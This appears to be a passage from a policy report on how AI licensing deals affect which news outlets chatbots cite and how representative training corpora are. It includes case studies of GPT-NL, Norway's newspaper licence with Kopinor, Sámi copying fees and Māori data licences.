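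The other four systems didn't favour Welt, so its prominence in ChatGPT's answers can't be explained simply by its being the easiest German newspaper for a machine to find. Something particular to ChatGPT must have raised it, and the contract is the obvious candidate. Nor does one newspaper have to dominate AI answers in a German-speaking market. A study by fög (2025), a research centre at the University of Zurich, found a fairly wide variety of Swiss media in answers from ChatGPT and Perplexity, with no type of outlet clearly dominant.

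Even so, the contract may have had its effect only by giving OpenAI more of Welt's text. It lets ChatGPT summarise Springer's paid articles, which the other systems may be unable to read. OpenAI's search could then favour Welt without anyone having decided to promote it.

### Partners among OpenAI's most-cited outlets

The pattern also appears in data from users' own questions. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 366,087 links from 12 models that people compared on a public testing site between March and May 2025. About 9% of the links led to news outlets. Yang didn't test for licensing, but all eight of the news sites that OpenAI's models cited most belonged to companies with OpenAI deals.

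| Outlet | Share of OpenAI models' news links | Google models | Perplexity models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 22.8% | Under 1% | 1.5% |
| AP | 12.2% | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Financial Times | 7.0% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Axios | 6.7% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Time | 3.9% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| El País | 2.5% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| AS | 2.4% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| The Atlantic | 1.5% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

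These eight sites received 59% of the news links from OpenAI's models. Popularity alone is unlikely to explain this, because Google's and Perplexity's models linked to few of the same sites.

But a deal didn't guarantee links. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, was missing from the OpenAI models' top 20, although Perplexity's models cited it unusually often. The Guardian, later ChatGPT's most-cited news outlet in Britain, had only 0.6%.

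Yang's data also complicate the German result. He studied OpenAI's models only through the API, and eight partners were at the top of his list. If OpenAI's deals affect the API too, the gap between the website and the API understates their effect in Germany. If they don't, something else explains the partners' high ranking. Yang says that an outside study of such systems can't identify the causes.

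#### Evidence from companies that sell visibility

The *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026) makes a much larger comparison, covering 129.3 million citations from June 2026. OtterlyAI, which sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers, and PressRanger, which sells a public relations platform, produced the study and have an interest in the result. On ChatGPT, cited pages from OpenAI's partners received an average of 10.2 citations each, 48% more than the 6.9 for pages from news publishers without any deal.

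The partners' advantage was almost as large, at 46%, across all seven platforms that the vendors tracked, so much of the advantage probably reflects the kind of publisher that gets a deal. Publishers that had signed only with OpenAI received 112% more citations per page than unlicensed publishers on ChatGPT, but 45% more on the other platforms. Their citation rate relative to unlicensed publishers was therefore about 46% higher on ChatGPT than elsewhere (2.12 / 1.45). Deals with Google and Perplexity brought no similar advantage on those companies' own platforms.

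That 46% could still overestimate favouritism. A publisher that signed only with OpenAI may be blocking other developers' crawlers, which would lower its count elsewhere. The vendors describe their results as an association. Dated news articles received 5.1% of the licensed publishers' citations, while product rankings, buying guides and reviews received 58.8%.

Partners' links may also get clicked more often. *Publishers with AI licensing deals have seven times the clickthrough rate* (Buttle, 2025) cites a figure from TollBit, a company that charges crawlers. The difference might arise because OpenAI displays partners' links more prominently, or because readers already know and trust the publishers' names.

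### Why partners might lead without any favour

Licensed partners can get more citations than other publishers simply because some unlicensed publishers block the AI company's crawler. Suppose ChatGPT cites each newspaper it can access ten times, whether or not the paper is licensed. If four of ten unlicensed papers block its crawler and get no citations, the unlicensed papers average six citations and the partners ten, so partners appear to have a 67% advantage. Paywalls can have the same effect if only partners give ChatGPT access to their paywalled articles.

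Whether to remove the effect of access from the comparison depends on the question. A reader who wants to know why one newspaper keeps appearing should count access as part of the deal's effect. A small publisher that offers its articles free and doesn't block ChatGPT already gives it full access, so it would want to know only whether partners rank higher for other reasons.

Popularity alone doesn't explain which outlets AI systems cite, so a study that compared licensed publishers only with equally popular outlets could mistake other qualities for an effect of licensing. In *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, Carragher (2026) compared five AI systems' citations with visits to news sites. The outlet that the systems cited most was also the most visited in only 21 of 76 countries. The systems' rankings of outlets had a median correlation of 0.65 with each other, whereas their shared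 link to popularity would produce a correlation of only about 0.26. The systems evidently favour some of the same outlets for reasons that traffic doesn't capture, such as reputation or pages that are easy to read automatically.

Licensing deals also don't seem to be the main reason that AI answers rely on so few outlets. In the median country, Gemini's citations were 2.08 times as concentrated as traffic on a standard index, and ChatGPT's were 1.35 times as concentrated, although OpenAI has signed deals with far more publishers than Google has. Nielsen (2026), in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms of access*, calculated from IPPR's figures that all four tools were more concentrated than British search, social media or direct visits had been in 2017, though he notes that the two sets of data aren't directly comparable.

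**Search ranking** matters because ChatGPT can cite only what its search finds. In Chen and Koudas's data, every page that ChatGPT cited had come up in its own search. Whether a page came up explained 32% of the differences in citations between pages of the same website, while features such as its length and layout explained 2.8%. Researchers can't control for this using a newspaper's Google rank, because ChatGPT rewrites each question and its search results rarely match Google's or Bing's.

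**The choice of partners** is the most basic problem. OpenAI's partners are mostly large publishers that would probably have been prominent without a contract. Chen and Koudas found a similar problem in advice to website owners. Pages with a block of frequently asked questions had 18.1% more citations than pages without one, but the difference disappeared when comparing pages of the same website, because prominent websites used such blocks more often.

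### Comparing citations before and after signing

Researchers can compare how often chatbots cite a newspaper before and after it signs a licensing contract. They usually can't compare its licensed pages with unlicensed ones, because most contracts cover the whole newspaper. A hypothetical study could ask ChatGPT and several rival chatbots the same news questions before and after the signing, and record the percentage of answers that cite each paper.

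| | ChatGPT, before | ChatGPT, after | Rivals, before | Rivals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper that signs with OpenAI | 4% | 9% | 4% | 5% |
| Similar paper with no deal | 4% | 6% | 4% | 5% |

The signing paper gains five points on ChatGPT, but it also gains one on the rivals, perhaps because it published a big story. That leaves four. The similar paper gains two points on ChatGPT and one on the rivals, so ChatGPT seems to have begun citing such papers slightly more whether or not they had a deal. Subtracting that extra point leaves an effect of three:

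$$[(9 - 4) - (5 - 4)] - [(6 - 4) - (5 - 4)] = 3 \text{ points}$$

The two papers shouldn't compete for the same links. If the signing paper took links from the other one, the subtraction would count each of those links twice and exaggerate the effect. A comparison paper from a neighbouring country with the same language would reduce this risk.

Researchers would need to study many newspapers and repeat their questions, because citations change even without new licensing deals. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, more than 40% of the pages that ChatGPT found for a question turned up in only one of 20 attempts. Chen and Koudas found that two fortnights of ChatGPT data, ten weeks apart, shared only 14% of the variation in citations within websites. If the newspapers signed deals in different months, researchers would be less likely to mistake the effect of a single ChatGPT update for an effect of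 the deals.

The researchers should also record when each paper lifted its block, opened its paywall and began supplying a feed, since these dates may differ from the announcement date. Papers that never blocked ChatGPT and have no paywall would test for favouritism most cleanly. Papers that lift a block without signing a deal would show how much access alone affects how often they appear in answers.

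Expiring contracts allow a second test. If answers linked to a newspaper less often after its contract ended, while the underlying model stayed the same, training couldn't be the cause.

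## Designs for keeping a corpus representative

Apart from any interest in links in answers, a publisher may want its text in the training corpus, and a reader may want other people's text there too. Several designs aim to keep licensing from narrowing the corpus, and a few are already in use. They act on the four quantities in the corpus-share formula: the amount of text (T), coverage (c), the share that passes the filter (q) and the sampling weight (w).

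| Design | What it changes | Main cost | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating scarce text | w | Computing time | The developer |
| Adjusting filters | q | Staff time | The developer |
| A national licence | c | Fees and negotiation | A public body and the publishers |
| Scanning old text | c | Scanning and correction | Libraries and their funders |
| Commissioning new text | T | Writers' pay | Whoever funds it |
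| A reserved share of fees | T or c, if the money goes into text | Income that other rightsholders give up | A society or a legislature |
| Fairer rules in societies | c | Administration | Members or a regulator |
| Disclosure of training content | Nothing directly | Staff time | A regulator |
| Equal terms for small developers | c, for those developers | Lower fees for owners | A society or a regulator |
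| Community licences | c, which may fall | Text that developers go without | The community |

### Repeating text that is already under licence

In the running invented example, licences cover 24 billion words from large publishers and 7 billion from small ones. Training on the small publishers' words eight times, which makes 56 billion words, brings their share from 23% back up to 70%.

But a model learns less from each repetition. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained hundreds of models and found that up to four passes through a text were nearly as good as the same amount of fresh text. By their estimate, *n* passes are worth about

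$$1 + 15.4 \times \left(1 - e^{-(n-1)/15.4}\right)$$

passes through fresh text. Eight passes are worth about 6.6, so the 56 billion words would teach the model roughly as much as 46 billion new ones. However many times the developer repeats a text, its value never exceeds 16.4 passes. Muennighoff and colleagues repeated a whole corpus rather than one part of it, so these figures are only a guide to the example.

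Developers of multilingual models already reweight their text, often much more heavily. For mT5, a model that covers 101 languages, Google's researchers raised the size of each language's text to the power of 0.3 before calculating its share of training, so a language with a thousandth as much text as another gets about an eighth as much training. If the developer used all of the larger language's text once, it would train on the smaller language's text 126 times, and the model would learn almost nothing from most of those passes.

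Reweighting takes little effort, and a developer can do it without asking anyone's permission, but it adds no new writers. If the 7 billion words come from papers in ten counties, the model learns those ten thoroughly and still has nothing from the others. Heavy repetition also makes a model more likely to memorise passages.

Raising coverage avoids both problems. If developers could use 90% of the small publishers' text, they would have 63 billion words, and the small publishers' share would be about 72% with no repetition. The obstacle is the number of contracts. If a typical small publisher holds 5 million words, the extra 56 billion words belong to 11,200 publishers. Separate contracts at $50,000 each would cost $560 million, while a collective licence that cut the cost to $500 per publisher would bring the total down to $5.6 million. Neither total includes payments for the text.

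A developer can also combine the two methods. With 40% coverage, it would have 28 billion words from small publishers, and two passes through them would be enough to reach 70%.

### GPT-NL, a corpus built on permission

The Dutch model GPT-NL is the most thorough attempt so far to build a national corpus only from text its developers have permission to use. Three public bodies run the project: the research organisation TNO, the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutions. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026) puts the public budget at €13.5 million.

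Part of the corpus is open for anyone to download. Its Dutch text comes to 36.4 billion tokens (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-NL Public Corpus*).

| Source of Dutch text | Tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal council documents | 14.1 | 39% |
| Other government, parliamentary, court and EU documents | 9.8 | 27% |
| English and Spanish YouTube transcripts, machine-translated | 6.2 | 17% |
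| Old books, newspapers and archives | 4.1 | 11% |
| Sentences made from the Wikidata database | 1.3 | 4% |
| Belgian company bylaws | 0.7 | 2% |
| Web pages, school materials and research | 0.2 | Under 1% |

Two-thirds of this Dutch text was written by or for public authorities. The developers included translated videos partly to make the authors more varied, but the original speakers used English or Spanish. The archive material the project collected is at least 100 years old.

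Van Oort and colleagues lost almost all their web pages because checking permissions took so much work. They began with 2.8 billion tokens of Dutch pages that seemed to carry a Creative Commons licence. They kept the most permissive licences, then checked by hand the sites with more than 250,000 words. Only 37 million words remained. As with the Common Pile, checking by hand left out most small sites.

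The developers got modern, edited prose from newspapers instead. In July 2025, NDP Nieuwsmedia, the trade association of private Dutch news publishers, agreed to supply articles from more than 30 national and regional titles. The news agency ANP also joined. TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025) puts the total at over 20 billion tokens and projects that this will double the amount of high-quality Dutch in the training data.

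The publishers were reluctant at first. According to TNO's *GPT-NL Progress Report #2* (2026), they worried mainly about what would happen to their articles once a model was trained on them. The developers added technical measures against extracting the articles, and publishers can withdraw. Computer Weekly reports that the team can't retrain the model for every withdrawal, so a publisher that leaves keeps receiving payments until the next version comes out.

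Those payments may be small. Publishers got nothing up front, and all contributors share half of the net licence revenue, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog. It is unclear whether any of this will reach the journalists. The arrangement suits a project with little money, but the publishers bear the risk that nobody buys the model.

#### Filters and weights

The GPT-NL team also tried to stop its filters from discarding dialect. A program that detects Dutch may give dialect a lower score and discard it, so before filtering each collection, team members read samples near the cut-off and adjusted it. This takes staff time but no licence, and any developer could do it.

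The team set sampling weights for a different purpose, generally repeating a collection less often if it judged the text likely to make the model's output harmful. Van Oort and colleagues say the historical archives contain a lot of harmful content but also a lot of Dutch cultural history. Repeating the archives less often reduces both by the same proportion.

#### How well the model works

GPT-NL did poorly in early tests, and on factual knowledge it scored barely better than guessing. Kluwer Copyright Blog compares its results with those of the smaller version of Apertus, the Swiss model whose developers used the open web but removed sites that refuse crawlers. That version did better on all four Dutch tests, which covered factual knowledge, summarising, reading comprehension and grammar, although it has fewer parameters than GPT-NL and no special focus on Dutch.

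The two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of permission, and the scores date from before GPT-NL's instruction tuning. Its developers designed it to work on documents that the user supplies, not to store many facts, which could explain its weak score for knowledge but not for summarising.

Still, the project gave up a lot of text. GPT-NL was trained on fewer than 55 billion tokens of Dutch, while a single web collection that the project declined to use has over 150 billion. The people whose writing is missing are mostly those with no association to negotiate for them, such as forum users and owners of small websites. Nobody had asked them for permission, and few of them had refused it.

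### Norway's licence for newspapers

Norway pays its newspapers a fixed annual sum to license their text for training language models, whether or not the models earn anything. The licence grew out of the Mímir experiment, in which copyrighted text improved Norwegian models. Publishers' and writers' organisations had followed that work in regular meetings. In the 2025 budget, Parliament then asked the National Library to provide language models for the country, with an initial NOK 20 million for organisation and computing, according to NTNU's *Large Language Models for Norwegian Contexts*.

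On December 19, 2025, the library signed a contract with Kopinor, the Norwegian collecting society for text and images. Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026) sets the fee at NOK 45 million a year, rising with inflation. That is about $4.5 million (assuming ten kroner to the dollar), less than a tenth of what OpenAI pays News Corp in an average year. If the licence covered only the 9 billion words of copyrighted newspapers used to train one of the Mímir models, the library would pay a twentieth of a cent per word each year.

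The main terms are these:

- The library may train on newspaper text that is more than a year old. Magazines, the trade press and pictures are excluded.
- If the Norwegian Industrial Property Office approves Kopinor as representative for this use, the licence extends to publishers that Kopinor doesn't represent.
- Publishers can take their titles out of future training. Every three months they can also list single articles for removal, for instance because of defamation or privacy.
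- The library alone chooses which publications go into each model.
- Either side can end the contract from January 2028 at the earliest under the normal notice rules. Models that the library has already released stay available.

The contract also includes a condition about representativeness, which is very rare in AI licensing. The library entered the agreement on the basis that the text left after opt-outs would be representative "in terms of volume, language, genre, and time period". If the text stops being representative, the library can ask for new terms, including a lower price, or leave the agreement immediately.

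This condition lets publishers opt out and lets the library respond to the resulting gap, but it is vague. Norwegian has two written standards, Bokmål and the much less common Nynorsk. Suppose a tenth of the newspaper text is in Nynorsk and the owners of half of it opt out. The Nynorsk share falls from 10% to about 5%. The contract doesn't specify whether that is too low, or which population the text should represent. The library also can't make publishers opt back in. It can only renegotiate or end the licence, and ending it would mean losing the remaining Nynorsk papers too.

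The library launched new models in its Borealis series in August 2026. Sigma2's *Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind it* (2026) describes a family of models for Bokmål, Nynorsk and Sámi, and reports that the developers used the licensed newspapers in both pre-training and fine-tuning. The contract also allows the library to start from a model that someone else has trained, and does not cover that model's earlier training. In that case, the licensed text would be added late to a corpus that nobody in Norway chose, and its effect could be small, as it was for the Mímir models that started from Mistral.

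Books are still missing. Kopinor's *Årsmelding 2025* (2026) mentions agreement on terms for books, but there was no contract by late spring 2026, according to *Analys och förberedelse för en bredare användning av Kungl. bibliotekets språkmodeller*, a report by Sweden's national library, Kungliga biblioteket. The report adds that the media companies' association, which negotiated the newspaper deal, represents publishers, not journalists or translators. How the two groups will divide the money is partly unsettled. The library expects costs to rise if each type of text needs a separate agreement.

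### Scanning old text and paying for new

A licence is of little use for text that exists only on paper. Norway could offer its newspapers for training because the National Library had already scanned most of the country's published heritage. Sweden has digitised far less. Its legal deposit law entitles the national library to the paper copy of a printed newspaper but not to the file sent to the printer, so staff scan pages that already exist in digital form. Requiring publishers to deposit these files would free staff to work on older material, at little cost to publishers.

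Kungliga biblioteket estimates that it would need another SEK 10 million a year for digitisation, as part of a SEK 40 million expansion of its work on language models. Its best argument for the money is its speech recognition model, KB-Whisper, which it trained on over 50,000 hours of Swedish speech with matching text. KB-Whisper gets half as many words wrong as a large international model. About 40% of the hours came from parliamentary debates, because parliament had kept both recordings and transcripts.

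Scanning archives can leave a corpus unrepresentative, because institutions keep records of themselves. The easiest archives to use are full of the words of politicians, judges and officials, as GPT-NL's corpus is. Sweden's Institute for Language and Folklore holds recordings of dialects and folk memories that would add quite different speakers, but they must be transcribed before a language model can learn from them as text.

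Commissioning new text can fill gaps that no archive covers, but it is expensive. If scanning and correcting a 400-word page cost ten cents, a hundred million words would cost $25,000. Commissioning the same number of words at ten cents each would cost $10 million, 400 times as much. Commissioning makes more sense for small amounts of very scarce text, such as interviews in a dialect that people rarely write. Even then, whoever pays chooses the speakers and subjects, and people may talk differently when they know the recording is for a machine.

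### Reserving money for a small language

Scanning and commissioning both need money. Open Future's proposed European levy would reserve part of its fund for archives, libraries and public media. Norway already has a reserved share, although the money comes from photocopying and similar uses rather than AI.

Since 1994, 1% of the copying fees distributed in Norway has gone to rightsholders among the Sámi, an Indigenous people of northern Europe. Their society, Sámikopiija, receives the money from Kopinor. Sámikopiija's *2025 jahkedieđáhus* (2026) puts the total so far at NOK 53.4 million. The latest yearly payment was NOK 2.9 million. After setting aside 16% for running costs, Sámikopiija divided the rest among seven associations. Publishers and newspapers got 39%, non-fiction writers and translators 28%, and the general authors' association 4%, or about NOK 106,000.

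A fixed share has an advantage over payment by use, because a survey of what schools copy could easily miss a language that few of them teach, just as a sample of radio broadcasts misses rarely played songs. Sámi writers are guaranteed 1% whatever the survey shows. They also divide the money themselves, so a national board can't decide which Sámi writing deserves support.

The effect on a training corpus would be modest. At an assumed NOK 1 a word, the NOK 2.4 million that Sámikopiija shared out would pay for 2.4 million new words a year, about 24 books. That matters for a small literature, but training a model takes far more text. The associations also have no duty to spend the money on new writing, let alone on text for AI.

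The newspaper licence for AI has no such share. One per cent of the licence fee would be NOK 450,000 a year. Sámikopiija isn't among the organisations Kopinor signed for, and it relies on the larger Nordic societies to follow AI questions. It was preparing a seminar on what AI means for Sámi rightsholders.

### Who has a vote in a collecting society

Collecting societies could represent more rightsholders by admitting anyone with a published work, which ASCAP resisted until competition and a court order changed its position. Open admission costs little, but if large members control the board, they can still write distribution rules or licence terms that give small rightsholders no reason to join.

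Suppose a society has ten large publishers that each earn $1 million from it and 1,000 small ones that each earn $1,000. If votes are proportional to income, the large publishers hold 91% of the votes. If each member has one vote, the small publishers hold 99% and could vote themselves most of the money, after which the large ones would leave. A society could instead require a majority of each group for any change to the distribution rules.

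Kopinor allocates its board seats by type of rightsholder. *Fordeling av kollektivt vederlag* (Levin, Smith-Meyer and Wøllo, 2024) lists seven groups that each nominate one board member, in addition to the chair. They include non-fiction writers, fiction writers, journalists and critics, visual artists, book publishers and press publishers. The member organisations negotiate how to divide the money, and a separate committee can settle disputes. In May 2025 the committee decided a dispute between two authors' unions over payments for adult fiction. This arrangement protects occupations well, but none of the seven seats is for a region or a minority language, so speakers of a small language depend on separate agreements such as Sámikopiija's.

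Voting rights also do little for members who don't hear about the meeting. Sámikopiija reports that its member associations often seem to miss its notices, and it now advertises meetings in two Sámi newspapers.

Published statistics would help outsiders judge whether a licensed corpus is representative. Kopinor discloses what it pays each organisation, from NOK 89.4 million for the publishers' association to NOK 137,000 for the critics. For AI licences, a society would also need to publish how many words its repertoire holds by language, region and size of publisher, and how many of those words their owners have released for training. Researchers could then calculate coverage for each group directly.

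### What developers have to disclose

Even perfect statistics from societies would not show what a developer did with the text. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025.

Developers use the template to list the main public datasets, the kinds of data and the websites they scraped. They must name the top 10% of domains by the amount of text scraped, though small companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Developers say whether they have contracts with rightsholders for licensed text, but they don't have to name the rightsholders. They give the size of the training data as a range, and the middle range for text is 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

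A newspaper can use such a list to find out whether a developer scraped its site if the site is large enough to appear, which a village weekly's usually isn't. The list also contains none of the numbers in the corpus-share formula. A developer could take equal amounts of text from two newspapers, discard most of one in filtering, repeat the other four times, and publish the same summary as a developer that treated both alike.

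GPT-NL's disclosure is much better. Its developers publish token counts for each open collection, from which readers can see that council documents dominate its open Dutch text, and they plan to release descriptions of the licensed collections. But the counts describe the open collections before the team repeated some of them. To show how well each group is represented, a summary would need to give its share of the tokens the model processed, including repeats. Shares by language and type of publisher would show this better than a list of sources, and would reveal much less of what developers may consider trade secrets.

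### Licences that small developers can afford

If only the largest companies can pay for text, a few corpora will shape most models. A non-exclusive licence, such as Norway's, at least leaves the text available to others. An exclusive deal would do the most harm in a small language. For example, if one archive holds 80% of the language's text and a single company buys exclusive rights to it, everyone else is left with the remaining 20%.

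Equal terms could mean that every company pays the same price or the same percentage of its revenue. Most start-ups could not afford a licence like Norway's at $4.5 million a year. At 1% of revenue, a start-up with revenue of $2 million would pay $20,000 for the same text that would cost a company with revenue of $50 billion $500 million. Publishers might fear that a large company would avoid the higher payment by buying a start-up that already has a licence. A contract could address this by ending the licence if the start-up is sold.

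Norway's library can reduce the other costs. If a developer gets permission from the rightsholders, the library will help deliver the files, so the developer doesn't have to collect and clean text from each paper.

Small developers can also build on a finished model without licensing the text. Because the law often prevents libraries from sharing training data, Kungliga biblioteket recommends that publicly funded Swedish models have open weights. The National Library of Norway (2026) lets others use its models commercially, but users may not deliberately recreate the training text or offer services whose main purpose is to replace the licensed newspapers. A start-up could therefore build a tool for drafting letters, but would need a separate agreement with the publishers to offer a chatbot that replaces their newspapers. GPT-NL's weights are available on request, for a fee.

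This route lets many builders benefit from one licence, but they also inherit any imbalance in the library's corpus. If the corpus has too little Nynorsk, so will their products, unless they add more.

### Communities that refuse or set conditions

All the designs so far are meant to correct for missing text, but some communities would rather keep control of their text than have it included in every model.

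Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, asked people in 2018 to record themselves reading Māori sentences. It collected more than 300 hours in ten days and used them to build its own speech recognition system. It declined to sell the recordings or release them openly. Its licence is named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori idea of guardianship. Te Hiku acts as a guardian of the data rather than its owner, and allows others to use it only in ways that benefit Māori.

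There are good reasons for such terms. New Zealand's schools punished children for speaking Māori well into the twentieth century, and many families lost the language. People who have worked to revive it may not want a foreign company to sell it back to them. They may also care more about who builds the tools than about how well a general chatbot speaks Māori.

African researchers have written licences that set conditions on the use of data without forbidding it. The Nwulite Obodo licence, drafted at the University of Pretoria, gives users in Africa and other developing countries easier terms than users in rich countries, who are expected to share benefits with the communities the data comes from. The Esethu licence, first applied to recordings of the South African language isiXhosa, puts income from outside users into collecting more data. This condition lowers coverage at first, but if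 it works, it will increase the amount of text later.

These licences are hard to enforce because a community can't easily check whether a model was trained on its data. Te Hiku could withhold its own recordings, but it couldn't stop developers from training on other recordings of Māori. OpenAI's speech model Whisper, for example, learned from about 1,400 hours of internet audio labelled as Māori.

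Requiring consent therefore makes a corpus less representative, and reweighting only partly corrects this. Suppose a community has 1,000 writers, half of whom distrust technology companies. If 80% of the distrustful writers and 20% of the others refuse to let developers use their work, the corpus is left with 100 distrustful writers and 400 others. A developer can restore the community's overall share by doubling the weight of its text, but the distrustful writers will still supply 20% of that text instead of 50%, so the corpus will misrepresent the community's opinions.

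Ignoring the refusals would make the corpus more representative, but it would take the decision away from the people concerned. It would be more honest to leave the gap and publish it, so that users know whose writing is missing. Some of the people harmed by the gap would have had no say in it, such as a teenager who wants homework help in Māori and gets poor answers. A community organisation that refuses on everyone's behalf has to weigh her interests too. It could offer the data for particular uses, or build the tool itself, as Te Hiku did with speech recognition.

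### The case against targets

Instead of these separate measures, a regulator could require corpora to match a population. Someone would then have to choose the population, and that power is easy to abuse. In a country where state media publish most of the news, for example, a government could choose published news as the population. A matching corpus would then come mostly from state media and still count as representative.

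The number of groups also grows quickly as a target includes more traits. A target for ten languages, five regions and three age groups has 150 combinations, and hardly any text exists for many of them. A developer could meet such a target only by repeating a few people's words many times or by generating text in their style, and neither method adds writing by the people who are missing.

Giving each language a share of the corpus proportional to its number of speakers might not make a better model. About 5 million people speak Norwegian, or 0.06% of the world's population. In a corpus of ten trillion words, a proportional share would be 6 billion words. The copyrighted books and newspapers in the Mímir experiment alone came to 27 billion. A strict proportional target would force a developer to discard most of the usable Norwegian text, and the English or Mandarin text that replaced it would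 improve the model very little.

A model needs a certain amount of text to learn a language, whatever share of the corpus that is. A minimum number of words for each language would therefore be more useful than a quota, and much easier to check. Text in related languages also helps. GPT-NL's developers added German and Danish to their corpus because earlier research had found that moderate amounts of similar languages improve a model's command of a smaller one.

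For dialects and specialist knowledge, a regulator or public funder could set targets for how well a model performs instead of what text it learns from. One such target is a maximum gap between the model's error rates for speakers of a dialect and for speakers of the standard language. The developer could then choose the cheapest way to close the gap. This works only for what tests measure well. A model can pass every test of Nynorsk grammar without having learned from any Nynorsk newspaper's reporting, so a buyer who cares about the reporting would still have to ask what was in the corpus.
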